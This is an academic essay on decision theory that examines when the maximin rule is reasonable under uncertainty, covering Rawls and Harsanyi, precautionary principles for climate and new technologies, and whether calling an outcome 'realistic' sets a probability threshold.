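The likelihood condition requires the chooser to judge the quality of the evidence. She may still have a view about likelihood, because she can sharply discount an estimate without discarding it. Suppose an acquaintance tells the retired teacher that one in five companies of this kind fails. If she doubts the figure and concludes only that the chance of failure is between 2 and 60 per cent, she has sharply discounted the estimate but still has a view about likelihood.

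Whether she may ignore this range depends on her payoffs. If keeping the pension is the better choice at both 2 and 60 per cent, the estimate makes no difference to her decision. If it is better at 60 per cent but worse at 2 per cent, she has a reason to find out more, and playing safe without doing so ignores information that might matter. So how poor the evidence must be depends on what the chooser might gain and lose, because evidence too weak to settle one decision may be enough to settle another.

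Under the small-gain condition, the chooser "can be sure of" the guaranteed minimum. But the teacher's pension fund could collapse. If she counts the pension as guaranteed, she has judged a collapse too improbable to matter, as Harsanyi did with heart attacks in his example of the two jobs. If she thinks a collapse is a real possibility, she has to compare two chances of ruin. Similarly, Rawls's parties can be sure of a satisfactory minimum only if his principles would work in practice. In 2001 he lets them assume that conditions in their society are reasonably favourable, which removes some of the doubt by stipulation.

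The grave-risk condition is mainly about value, although the phrase "hardly accept" might also refer to probability. But the condition holds only if the rejected options really have outcomes that one could hardly accept, so someone must have decided to include those outcomes among the possibilities. In 2001 Rawls assumed that there are realistic social circumstances in which the principle of utility would restrict the religious or political freedom of small minorities for the benefit of a large majority. "Realistic" presumably excludes some circumstances that are merely conceivable. If so, Rawls was judging, without giving a number, that these restrictions are probable enough to count.

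### How the conditions lower the break-even probability

The small-gain and grave-risk conditions also lower how likely the bad outcome must be before playing safe maximises expected utility. This break-even probability is p* = g/(g + L), which falls when the possible gain g is small or the possible loss L is large.

| Case | Possible gain g | Possible loss L | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|---|
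| Equal stakes | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Graver loss | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Smaller gain | 1 | 100 | 0.99% |
| Small gain and grave loss | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| No gain | 0 | 999 | 0 |

If the possible gain and loss are equal, a person who maximises expected utility plays safe only if the loss is at least as likely as the gain. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 999, the same person plays safe if the probability of the loss is at least one in a thousand. It takes much less evidence to show that a probability is at least one in a thousand than to show that it is at least one half. The retired teacher has no idea how often new companies fail, but she can be confident that more than one in a thousand do.

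This also explains how the conditions work together. As p* falls, a chooser can rely on worse evidence, because even a wide range of probabilities may lie entirely above it. The teacher, whose range is 2 to 60 per cent, can decide if her p* is 0.1 per cent but not if it is 50 per cent.

Rawls's phrase "very little, if anything" covers two cases that require different judgments of likelihood. If the chooser cares nothing for further gains, g is zero, and the risky option can never turn out better than the safe one. The safe option then weakly dominates the risky one, meaning it is at least as good in every circumstance and better in at least one. To prefer the safe option, the chooser only needs to accept that the bad outcome is possible.

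If g is above zero, however small, the chooser must judge that disaster is more than barely possible. With a gain of 0.001 and a loss of 999, for example, p* is about one in a million. Someone with good evidence that the chance of disaster is one in a billion would still have higher expected utility by taking the risk. So the value conditions can greatly weaken the likelihood judgment required, but they reduce it to bare possibility only in the limit.

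Making the loss infinite would also bring p* down to zero. Daskal argues that Rawls and Harsanyi fundamentally disagree about continuity, the requirement that maximin violates. He thinks a follower of Rawls would do best to reject continuity. On this view, no gain above some point on the scale of value, perhaps the possession of basic liberties, could justify any additional risk of falling below that point. Daskal remarks that the small-gain condition would then be superfluous, because even an enormous gain would not justify the risk. He suspects that Rawls equivocates between this argument and a more utilitarian one in which the size of the gain matters.

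Rejecting continuity has a serious drawback, because the failure of continuity led to the absurd advice about the flight to Chicago. Daskal considers the philosopher Dale Dorsey's view that such breaks in value are common. Dorsey thinks, for example, that there is a break between the value of a life project, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player, and that of avoiding a mild headache. Daskal replies that a risk to one of his projects would deter him from treating a headache, but not if the risk were slim enough. People who take ibuprofen despite its small risks act as if they agree. Rawls did not want to go this far either. In 2001 he said he had not had in mind a natural level below which utility drops to minus infinity.

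Likelihoods would still matter even if there were a break in value. A person who accepts such a break tries to maximise their chance of staying above it, and compares other gains only when these chances are equal. This gives the same advice as maximin if one option is certain to keep them above the break and the others are not. Otherwise, they have to judge which option is more likely to keep them above it.

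### Harsanyi's reply that the two rules agree

Harsanyi thinks maximin is reasonable only where it is "essentially equivalent" to maximising expected utility, meaning that the option it recommends has the highest expected utility, or close to it. Where the two rules give very different results, he thinks maximising expected utility is always the reasonable one.

When a chooser compares a safe option with a single risky one, the small-gain condition ensures that Harsanyi's test is met. A chooser who plays safe never gives up more than g in expected utility. She gives up g if the bad outcome is impossible, less if it has some probability, and nothing once that probability reaches p*. If g is 1 and L is 999, she loses half a unit by playing safe when the chance of disaster is one in two thousand, but 99 units by taking the risk when the chance is one in ten.

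Harsanyi is therefore right that the two rules roughly agree in these cases, but this is less damaging to Rawls than it sounds. The chooser can see from the outcomes alone, without any view about the probability, that caution gives up at most g. They do not have to calculate expected utilities to check that maximin agrees. A person who knows only that they have one unit to gain and 999 to lose has a good reason to be cautious without assuming that the disaster is certain.

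The conditions also remove most of the conflict between maximin and expected utility over the election bets. Maximin favoured the sure payment there, even though the payment did not have the highest expected utility at any probability of candidate X winning. But a winning bet was worth 6 units more than the payment, so the small-gain condition did not hold. If the sure payment is 9.9 units instead, it has the highest expected utility whenever X's chance of winning is between 1 and 99 per cent.

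Harsanyi's "almost as high" is harder to apply to a series of choices, because small sacrifices add up. Suppose someone faces a thousand choices, each offering a gain of 1 with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous loss of 999 instead. Playing safe every time gives up about 999 units of expected utility, as much as one disaster would. Taking every risk carries only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any disaster. A person who knew these figures would be foolish to follow maximin throughout, even though each cautious choice sacrifices little. Rawls's parties avoid this problem because they choose once and for all, but a regulator who applies the same rule to one product after another does not.

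By 2001 Rawls accepted that using maximin under his conditions is compatible with maximising expected utility, as long as "utility" means only a ranking of how well the options serve the parties' fundamental interests. He considered the objection that this makes his argument utilitarian. The objector imagines a curve showing how well off people are under different social arrangements, which falls steeply below the guaranteed minimum and is almost flat above it. Even someone who wanted to maximise average utility would then choose Rawls's principles. Rawls answered that his utility function represents the needs of free and equal citizens, while utilitarians traditionally begin with what people actually want or enjoy.

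### Whether anyone cares so little for more

If the possible gain above the minimum is large, most of this defence of maximin fails. In Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, de Jasay treats the small-gain and grave-risk conditions as special psychological assumptions and questions whether rational people in general would satisfy them. His doubt about small gains is plausible because Rawls's parties do not know what they will want from life, and some ambitions, such as running an observatory or sailing round the world, take far more than an adequate income.

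In 2001, Rawls replied that the parties are cautious because of whom they represent. He now described them as trustees for citizens, who have interests that a responsible trustee would not gamble with. His best example was religion. A trustee could secure equal liberty of conscience for everyone, or could risk it on the chance that the person they represent belongs to the majority religion and would enjoy even greater freedom. Rawls thought a trustee who took this gamble would show that they did not understand what religious belief is.

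This argument is persuasive about what believers stand to lose, but less persuasive that they would care so little for the possible gain, since many believers have fought to make their own religion dominant. Rawls could answer that they would not have risked the suppression of their faith to achieve dominance, but this supports the grave-risk condition rather than the small-gain condition.

When applied to income, the small-gain condition weakens Rawls's case for the difference principle. If people cared very little for anything above a satisfactory minimum, they would have no strong reason to make that minimum as high as possible, as the difference principle requires. A principle that maximized average utility while guaranteeing a decent income would suit them almost as well. This may be why Rawls does not use the maximin conditions when he compares the difference principle with that alternative.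 Daskal reaches a similar result from the idea of a break in value. He argues that this idea cannot justify the difference principle, though it may support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties.

Rawls also clarified that the guaranteed minimum is the position of the least advantaged people in a society that fully carries out his two principles, which would include equal liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income, rather than bare subsistence. This makes it much easier to believe that people would want little more than the minimum, but harder to believe that they can be sure of getting it, because a just society is harder to guarantee than a small pension. A defender of maximin who makes the minimum more attractive must therefore claim more certainty about what the cautious option will provide.

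### Whether the dispute is moral

Part of the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi may be moral rather than about rational choice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people often mistake a moral dispute for a technical one about decision theory. On his account, Rawls keeps probabilities out of the original position to express ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Harsanyi assumes equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, which combines everyone's interests into a single total. Moehler thinks formal methods cannot show which of them is right, because each model already depends on the moral ideal it represents.

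An example with the same payoffs shows why this is plausible. Suppose a country of ten million people can make most of them better off by 1 unit each by taking away the basic liberties of the other thousand, who would each lose 999 units. A person with an equal chance of being anyone has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being a victim, well below the p* of one in a thousand, and would gain about 0.9 units of expected utility by accepting the arrangement. A single chooser who follows maximin therefore gives up little expected utility by rejecting it. Across the population, however, the gain totals 9 million units. A utilitarian and Rawls can disagree about whether to give that up without either being mistaken about probability. The utilitarian will think it a great deal to lose, and Rawls will answer that the thousand victims cannot reasonably be expected to accept their position for the sake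 of a small benefit to everyone else.

If Moehler is right, the likelihood condition holds in the original position because Rawls had moral reasons to design it that way. Nobody can design an actual decision to exclude the relevant evidence. A government deciding whether to license a pesticide must use whatever evidence scientists have collected, and it can discount their estimates sharply only if that evidence is in fact poor.

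## Gardiner's precautionary principle and Sunstein's alternative conditions

Governments that regulate pesticides, new crops or carbon emissions often appeal to a precautionary principle, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow this rule and still weigh costs against benefits in the usual way. A European conference on threats to the seas went much further in 1994, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, calls these weak and strong versions of the principle.

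Strong versions of the precautionary principle resemble maximin because they focus on the worst case regardless of the possible benefits. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used this resemblance to seek a principle that captured the guiding idea of precaution and could withstand its critics. He thought Rawls's conditions for maximin could supply one.

### How a strong principle defeats itself

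The most serious objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything, including precautions. In a well-known version from 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson considered a rule that requires people to act against any catastrophe that is merely possible. In his example, as Clarke retells it, the US government is deciding whether to cut carbon emissions under the Kyoto Protocol. Climate change could be catastrophic, so the rule requires the cuts. But the cuts would force Americans to change the way they live, which might cause a global depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship. That would also be a catastrophe, and it is possible, so the rule forbids the cuts too.

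Manson compares the problem to an objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because belief requires little sacrifice and may get them into heaven. The objection is that Thor might exist, and might admit to heaven only those who believe in him and in no other god. Pascal's reasoning would then support both believing in God and not believing in God.

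The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches the paradox another way. Strict testing of a new drug keeps it from patients, and if the drug works, some who could have lived will die. A strong principle would therefore rule out both the tests and the untested drug. A defender of precaution can escape Manson's version by refusing to count fanciful catastrophes, but not Sunstein's, because the deaths of people waiting for a drug are an ordinary possibility.

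### Gardiner's four conditions

Gardiner begins with a choice that Sunstein (2024) quotes in full in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A leads to either a gain of $100 or being shot, and option B to either a gain of $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, and most people with no idea of the likelihoods would choose it too. Sunstein remarks that A might be better if it had a 99.99999 per cent chance of yielding the $100 and B had the same chance of ending in the slap. The chance of being shot would be one in ten million, the sort of risk people accept when they drive to the shops.

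Gardiner concludes that people should take precautions by maximin only under four conditions. He calls the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle.

1. The decision makers lack information about the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or have reason to discount it sharply.
2. They "care relatively little for potential gains" above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. They face "unacceptable alternatives", meaning that the options maximin rejects have outcomes one can hardly accept.
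4. The outcomes considered are "in some appropriate sense" realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's first three conditions are Rawls's likelihood, small-gain and grave-risk conditions, but his small-gain condition is weaker. Rawls requires that the chooser care "very little, if anything" for the possible gain, while Gardiner requires only "relatively little", and a person can care a great deal about a gain and still care little for it relative to a catastrophe. The break-even probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand both for a gain of 1 and a loss of 999 and for a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 999,000. But if the chance is really one in a million, playing safe gives up about 1 unit of expected utility in the first case and about 999 in the second.

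Gardiner added the fourth condition, realism, to stop the principle from recommending action against purely theoretical catastrophes. Clarke notes that Gardiner admitted he had not found a principled way to tell realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

Clarke says the principle avoids Manson's paradox because it is comparative. A strong precautionary principle assesses one action at a time, so it can forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them, whereas maximin compares the two. Comparison prevents this contradiction but does not ensure useful advice. If every conceivable outcome counts, either policy could end in a dictatorship or something worse, and maximin may give no reason to prefer one to the other. The realism condition is meant to exclude such outcomes. The chooser then still needs at least one option whose worst outcome is acceptable.

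Even then, the worst outcomes may be hard to rank. Clarke imagines one climate policy that risks extreme warming and another that risks extreme famine, with no rational way to decide which outcome would be worse. Maximin could not then choose between the two policies.

### Whether the principle covers too few cases

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner's everyday example of his principle is buying insurance. A householder may have no idea how likely a fire is, but the premium is small and losing an uninsured house would be ruinous. Clarke objects that the small-gain condition excludes most of the cases people argue about, because campaigners usually invoke precaution when there is a lot to gain, and urge others to set the gains aside.

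His example is genetically modified (GM) crops. Supporters claim that these could give the world a secure food supply. Opponents reply that the crops probably won't, and that there are other ways to achieve this. Gardiner interprets these replies as arguments that the small-gain condition holds. Clarke finds this highly implausible, because opponents who go to such lengths to discuss food security presumably care about it a great deal.

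Gardiner and Sunstein are each right about one of the replies. If the world can secure its food supply without GM crops, the crops add little to what the cautious option already provides, and people can care little about that addition however much they care about food. This supports Gardiner. But the claim that the crops probably won't bring food security is about how likely the gain is, not how large. If food security is worth 100 units and the crops have a 1 per cent chance of bringing it about, the gain is small only in expected value, which is 1 unit. Anyone who relies on this to satisfy the small-gain condition is using a probability for the benefits while claiming to have none for the harms.

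A judgment about likelihood can also affect which options people compare. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in 1983 that maximin is the right rule for nuclear power, on the assumption that the alternatives have equally good best outcomes. He dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options" because the doubts about them were too great. Sunstein, quoting this four decades later, asks what probability judgment Elster was implicitly making. Sunstein also thinks that nuclear power and GM crops now look badly out of date as examples of when to use maximin, though he does not treat this as an objection to the general idea.

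A defender of Gardiner could accept that the principle covers few cases. Rawls restricted maximin severely because the unrestricted rule gives absurd advice, and a precautionary principle that applied to every dispute about a new technology would probably do the same. Alternatively, a defender could interpret the small-gain condition so that it fits more cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The condition could then hold even when the gains are large. But this is the kind of break in value that Daskal considered on Rawls's behalf, and it too seems to forbid even tiny risks.

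Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that it makes little sense to reduce precaution to one rule. Gardiner claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about some core cases, including the main environmental ones. Thalos argues that a handful of practices from navigation, taken together, match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices as weaker or stronger than each other.

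Precautions at sea might differ from maximin. A crew can post a lookout, slow down in fog and keep well clear of shoals. None of these guarantees a minimum, but each gives the crew more time or information to correct a mistake. Someone who uses maximin to choose once between fixed options has no later decision for a lookout to inform. If Thalos is right, Gardiner has described one form of precaution rather than what is central to it. Maximin could still be reasonable where Gardiner's conditions hold, which is the claim that matters for the question of likelihood.

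### Climate change as a test case

In 2006 Gardiner thought that reasonable people could see climate change as meeting Rawls's conditions. The climate system is so complex that the size, distribution and timing of the damage are uncertain, but the damage is likely to be high and may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would cost a great deal in absolute terms, but he cited the view that the world economy could manage it.

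Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, is less definite about the likelihood condition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns probabilities to many of its projections, but most of these probabilities come from expert judgment rather than directly from causal mechanisms. For someone who trusts them, climate change is a risk in the technical sense, and Gardiner thinks many of the probabilities are high enough, and the damage bad enough, to justify serious action. The precautionary principle may apply for someone who distrusts them and so faces uncertainty instead. Either way, he argues, doubts about the probabilities are a poor reason to do nothing.

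The small-gain condition is more contentious. Sunstein objects that it makes the principle trivial, because everyone already agrees that people should eliminate a possible catastrophe if they would lose almost nothing by doing so. He also objects that climate change does not satisfy it. If nations followed maximin, he writes in 2024, they would spend enormous sums at once on reducing emissions, and the resulting energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty significantly.

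Gardiner answered earlier versions of both complaints by arguing that a large sum of money is not necessarily a large loss. Suppose people could rule out catastrophic climate change, and guarantee everyone a decent quality of life, by accumulating luxury goods two years more slowly. The luxuries might be worth a great deal of money, but people could still care relatively little about the delay. He concluded that the real dispute is about what it means to care little for a gain, which is an ethical question.

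This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, because the sacrifice in his example is large. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about energy prices, because a family that can no longer heat its home loses more than a luxury. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on who pays for the policy. Gardiner's example also assumes that people know of a policy that would rule out the catastrophe and leave everyone with a decent life.

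Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, deny that they do. They accept that climate change could realistically end human civilisation, but dispute that we face a choice between risking this and avoiding it at relatively low cost. They claim that nobody yet knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like for the whole world, or how to build one in time. They add that no single agent makes the choice. An elected government that adopts an ambitious policy may lose power to one that abandons it, and a country that acts alone may see its polluting industries move abroad. They also think that measures against climate change may themselves carry catastrophic risks.

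Their last point is the most damaging, because the realism condition cannot remove this version of Manson's problem. Gardiner could exclude Manson's dictatorship as unrealistic, but if rapid decarbonisation carries a credible risk of catastrophe, he cannot exclude that outcome, and the chooser has no option that guarantees an acceptable minimum. The chooser could still prefer decarbonisation because it is much less likely to end in disaster, but they would then be comparing likelihoods, which maximin does not use.

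Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, also doubts that the conditions hold for climate change. He still thinks it sensible to take precautions against the worst cases, so a critic of Gardiner's principle need not oppose strong climate policy.

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon defends drastic precautions against climate catastrophes with another argument drawn from Rawls. She finds two Rawlsian arguments for a strong precautionary principle persuasive, but relies more on the one about "unbearable strains", which draws on Rawls's point about agreements made in good faith. On this argument, a policy that might leave later generations in a position they could not accept would be unjust to them, even if the people choosing it stood to gain a lot. Her argument does not require anyone to care little for gains. McKinnon thinks that severe uncertainty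 strengthens the case for precaution. But her argument also needs some limit on which possibilities count, because almost any policy might conceivably leave somebody in an unbearable position.

### Sunstein's four situations

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers the rule as a practical matter for regulators. He thinks it is generally a terrible idea, likely to reduce well-being, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive. The illustrations in the table below are not his, and they assume that a $1 billion precaution would eliminate the danger.

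| Situation | Illustration | Likelihood judgment required |
|---|---|---|
| The worst case is very bad and not improbable | A 20 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion | A probability, or a lower bound of 10 per cent |
| The worst case is highly improbable but bad enough to matter on expected value | A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $500 trillion, an expected loss of $5 billion | A probability, or a lower bound of one in 500,000 |
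| The probability distribution has a fat tail | Losses ten times as large are only ten times less likely | The shape of the distribution |
| Knightian uncertainty | An unknown chance of losing $500 trillion | That the loss is possible |

In the first two situations, Sunstein says that eliminating the worst case may make sense under conventional cost-benefit analysis. Maximin adds nothing to that analysis and happens to give the same answer, as Harsanyi said it would wherever it was reasonable.

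Sunstein describes fat tails as distributions in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Statisticians usually mean only that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x is 1/x, for any x of at least 1. Losses between 100 and 1,000 are then a tenth as likely as losses between 10 and 100, but ten times as large, so each range adds the same amount to the expected loss, about 2.3 units. Losses between a million and ten million also add that amount. A regulator who ignored the extreme losses because they were rare would leave out much of the expected damage. This is a strong reason to pay attention to the worst cases, but it depends on knowing something about their probabilities.

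That leaves Knightian uncertainty as the only situation on the list in which regulators might follow maximin without probabilities, and Sunstein says only that the rule "may make sense" there. In 2024 he explains more fully that it makes sense when the worst case is much worse under one option than under the other, neither option offers far greater gains, and following maximin would not lead to extremely significant losses. He presents this account as building on Rawls and Gardiner, and it is close to their small-gain and grave-risk conditions.

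Sunstein illustrates the limits of maximin with a new technology. Compared with a ban, allowing it could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, so maximin favours the ban. Sunstein thinks a regulator might reasonably refuse to follow maximin if $10 million is not a big deal, and might even choose by the best case instead. An expected-utility calculation supports him. If money stands for utility and these are the only two outcomes, a ban maximises expected utility only if the probability of the bad outcome is above 2,000/(2,000 + 10), or about 99.5 per cent.

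Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It needs more information about value than maximin does, because a regulator who asks how much caution might cost must know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. Sunstein thinks regulators often know this, though he doubts it in some cases, such as when they compare the losses from a pandemic with the cost of huge efforts to control it.

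He also thinks regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty. More often they can put bounds on the probability but can't be more precise, for example when they place the chance of a catastrophe between 1 and 5 per cent. He grants that following maximin regardless of these bounds could be a mistake. Maximin would require a regulator to eliminate the risk of a terrible outcome whatever the cost, even if the chance was known to be between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. A reasonable regulator will therefore use the bounds when they are available.

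### Precautions that forfeit large gains

Sunstein's main worry about maximin, in both papers, is what precautions might cost. He imagines a society facing up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90 per cent. Each hazard is expensive to eliminate. A society that followed maximin might spend everything on a single possible catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent extremely bad events that were almost certain to occur.

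Maximin may give even worse guidance than he suggests. If twenty hazards could each destroy a society and it can afford to eliminate only one, its worst outcome is destruction whichever one it eliminates, and also if it spends nothing, so maximin gives it no reason to eliminate any. For the same reason, maximin assigns no value to making a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, and many real precautions can do no more than that.

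In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak avoids this insensitivity by arguing that policymakers should give more weight to the worse possible consequences of a policy but still give some weight to the better ones. She expects this approach to lead to recommendations similar to those of a precautionary principle in many cases, while taking account of the costs of precaution. But the theory of risk that Peres attributes to her uses probabilities to weight outcomes, so it gives up what made maximin attractive under uncertainty, namely that maximin doesn't require probabilities.

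Sunstein also reminds regulators that new technologies may bring "miracles", his term for extraordinarily large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. Maximin ignores these benefits. Ignorance of their probability can't justify this, since the probability of the catastrophe is often unknown too. Gardiner can justify ignoring the benefits if people care relatively little about them, but that becomes less plausible as the benefits get larger.

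Sunstein uses artificial intelligence as an example. He thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the probability that it will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. He also expects that eliminating its worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. On his own account, maximin is hard to defend in this situation. Yet he ends the 2024 paper by calling strong protective measures reasonable, including for artificial intelligence, where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He does not derive this conclusion from maximin or any other rule, and says that the hardest cases require a judgment that decision theory cannot provide.

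## Whether calling an outcome realistic sets a probability threshold

Gardiner added the realism condition to exclude fanciful catastrophes, but he had no principled way to tell them from credible ones. Some philosophers think that any workable test must be a probability threshold. If they are right, a regulator who puts a catastrophe on the list of outcomes has already judged that its probability is high enough to matter. That makes it awkward for the regulator to justify using maximin by saying that nobody can estimate that probability.

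### From evidence to a threshold

The argument has five steps.

1. To call an outcome realistic, a chooser needs some evidence that it could happen.
2. This evidence gives the outcome some evidential probability, which is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that it will happen.
3. To dismiss an outcome as unrealistic is to judge that the evidence for it is too weak.
4. The realism condition is therefore a de minimis threshold, a level of probability below which the chooser ignores a possible harm.
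5. Anyone who applies the condition has probabilities, which conflicts with the claim that probabilities are missing.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the first two steps. He credits the philosopher Dominic Roser with the conclusion that where people can identify real possibilities, there must be at least some evidential probabilities. Roser counts many things as evidence about the climate, including science's record of forecasting long-term trends and even scientists' tone of voice when they discuss the dangers.

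The philosopher Martin Peterson and others drew the link between weak evidence and a probability threshold. Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (2014) reports wide agreement that a reasonable precautionary principle must let people ignore sufficiently improbable risks. Such risks are called "de minimis", after a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to substances that can in principle cause cancer but are extremely unlikely to in the quantities people use. Carter and Peterson think it would be absurd to take precautions against a food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

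Someone who agrees with Keynes that many probabilities have no numerical value could still accept the second step, because the argument needs only a rough range. The fourth step is more doubtful. Evidence can be "too weak" because it makes an outcome improbable, or because there is so little of it that it hardly supports any conclusion. Also, a probability threshold that admits one outcome must admit every outcome that is at least as probable. If the realism condition lets a chooser count one outcome as realistic and dismiss a likelier one, it is not a probability threshold, and the fourth step fails.

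### Unclear probabilities

Hopster removes the conflict in the fifth step by taking the likelihood condition to mean that probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Gardiner's wording covers both decision makers who have no information about probabilities and those who have some but should discount it sharply. Hopster thinks only the second group can use the realism condition, because someone with no evidence about an outcome could not identify it as a real possibility. In an invented example, scientists put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1 and 18 per cent, and separately say how reliable they think this range is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence.

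Hopster's version of the precautionary principle begins with a minimum standard of evidence. Once a threat meets it, the worse the possible harm, the less further evidence is needed to justify precautions. A threat that doesn't meet the minimum doesn't justify precautions, however severe the possible harm. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health. The alleged harm is enormous, but he thinks the fear has no credible scientific basis, so it doesn't call for precautions.

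This makes Gardiner's conditions consistent, but it raises the question of why someone with rough probabilities should not use them. Hopster answers that threats like the collapse of the ice sheet pose a dilemma for cost-benefit analysis. Analysts who include such a threat get no clear result, because they have no precise probability for it, but leaving it out ignores something that plainly matters. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hopster quotes, thinks analysts should assign the best probabilities they can and carry on. Hopster replies that this would make their results look more precise than they are.

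The dilemma is less general than Hopster suggests. As in the retired teacher's choice about her pension, a range of probabilities gives a clear result if the break-even probability p* lies outside it. Analysts who put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 and 18 per cent fail to get a clear result only if p* lies inside that range, for instance at 5 per cent. A precautionary principle could add to their calculation only in such cases.

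### Understanding how a catastrophe would happen

Hopster says that the evidence for a real possibility could in principle be a probability, but that another approach may work as well or better in practice. The philosopher Henry Shue had proposed one in a 2010 essay on climate change. He argued that people should take a possible disaster seriously if they understand the process that would cause it and the preconditions for that process are being met, even if they don't know how probable the disaster is. Also in 2010, Gregor Betz treated predictions about what is possible as a separate kind of prediction, which scientists can justify without deriving it from probabilities.

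The West Antarctic ice sheet fits Shue's account well. Its collapse could raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres in the long run and would probably be irreversible after a certain point. Scientists find it hard to estimate how fast the ice will melt or where that point is, but they know how warming could cause a collapse, and the warming is under way. No one has a comparable understanding of how carbon cuts could lead to the dictatorship in Manson's story.

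A defender of the threshold argument could correctly reply that knowledge of a process is evidence, and therefore affects the probability, but it doesn't follow that the chooser is applying a threshold. A mechanic who sees that a lorry has badly worn brakes, and knows it is about to go down a steep hill, can warn the driver that the brakes might fail. Her evidence bears on how probable the failure is, but she gives the warning because of the brakes and the hill, without asking whether the probability is above 1 in 10,000.

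But if an understood process were the only basis for calling an outcome realistic, people would have to ignore some well-supported dangers. Doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer before anyone could explain in detail how. A sensible version of the account must therefore accept other kinds of good evidence. Hopster's list of considerations is broader than Shue's and includes independent lines of evidence, the degree and quality of expert agreement, and historical precedents, as well as understanding of the process.

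### A lottery win and a health scare

Comparing two cases shows whether a more realistic outcome, in this sense, is always more probable. In the first, a woman holds one of ten million tickets in a lottery that will have exactly one winner. Her chance of winning is one in ten million, but winning is a live possibility because everyone knows how the draw works, she has bought a ticket, and the draw is tonight. In the second, there is a rumour that a new kind of phone mast causes a fatal illness, but no study supports it and nobody has suggested how a mast could cause one.

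Many people would call the win a real possibility and the illness a groundless scare, yet some of them would think the rumour more likely to be true than the win is to happen. To think it less likely, they would have to expect to be wrong less than once, on average, if they dismissed ten million equally poor rumours. They might instead put the chance that the rumour is true at 1 in 100,000.

| Test of realism | Lottery win, 1 in 10 million | Health scare, 1 in 100,000 |
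|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 1 in 10,000 | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Probability of at least 1 in a million | Dismissed | Counted |
| Probability of at least 1 in 100 million | Counted | Counted |
| An understood process whose preconditions are met | Counted | Dismissed |

If these probabilities are right, no probability threshold would class the win as realistic and the scare as unrealistic, so Shue's account of realism does not set a de minimis threshold.

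One reply is that the probabilities are wrong, because evidential probability depends on the evidence, not on how nervous people are, and no evidence supports the rumour. But the evidence also includes people's record of making mistakes. Hopster cites work by Toby Ord and colleagues showing that the chance of a flaw in a scientific analysis may be much larger than the probability the analysis gives. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance of harm, a thousand times the original estimate. So it is hard to be sure that even a very poor rumour is less likely to be true than a given ticket is to win.

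A better reply is that the lottery win is possible but should not affect many decisions. The woman would be foolish to quit her job this afternoon because she might be rich tonight. So people may use "realistic" to mean either that an outcome could happen or that it deserves weight in a decision.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives an example where an equally remote outcome does seem to deserve weight. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, although the drive carries a small risk of killing somebody. But they would not enter an innocent person in a draw where one marked ticket means death, even if that were how to get the painkillers. Smith thinks they would have to take that possible death into account however many blank tickets there were, even if the draw were less likely than the drive to kill someone.

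His explanation is that a fatal accident on a short drive would be abnormal, because something would have to go wrong, such as the brakes failing or someone running in front of the car. The marked ticket coming up would be as normal as any other result. Smith therefore proposes that people may ignore outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal given their evidence, rather than sufficiently improbable ones. This proposal seems to lead to the same conclusions as Shue's account about the woman's ticket and the phone masts. Her win would need no special explanation, but if the masts caused a fatal illness, someone would have to explain why researchers had missed it.

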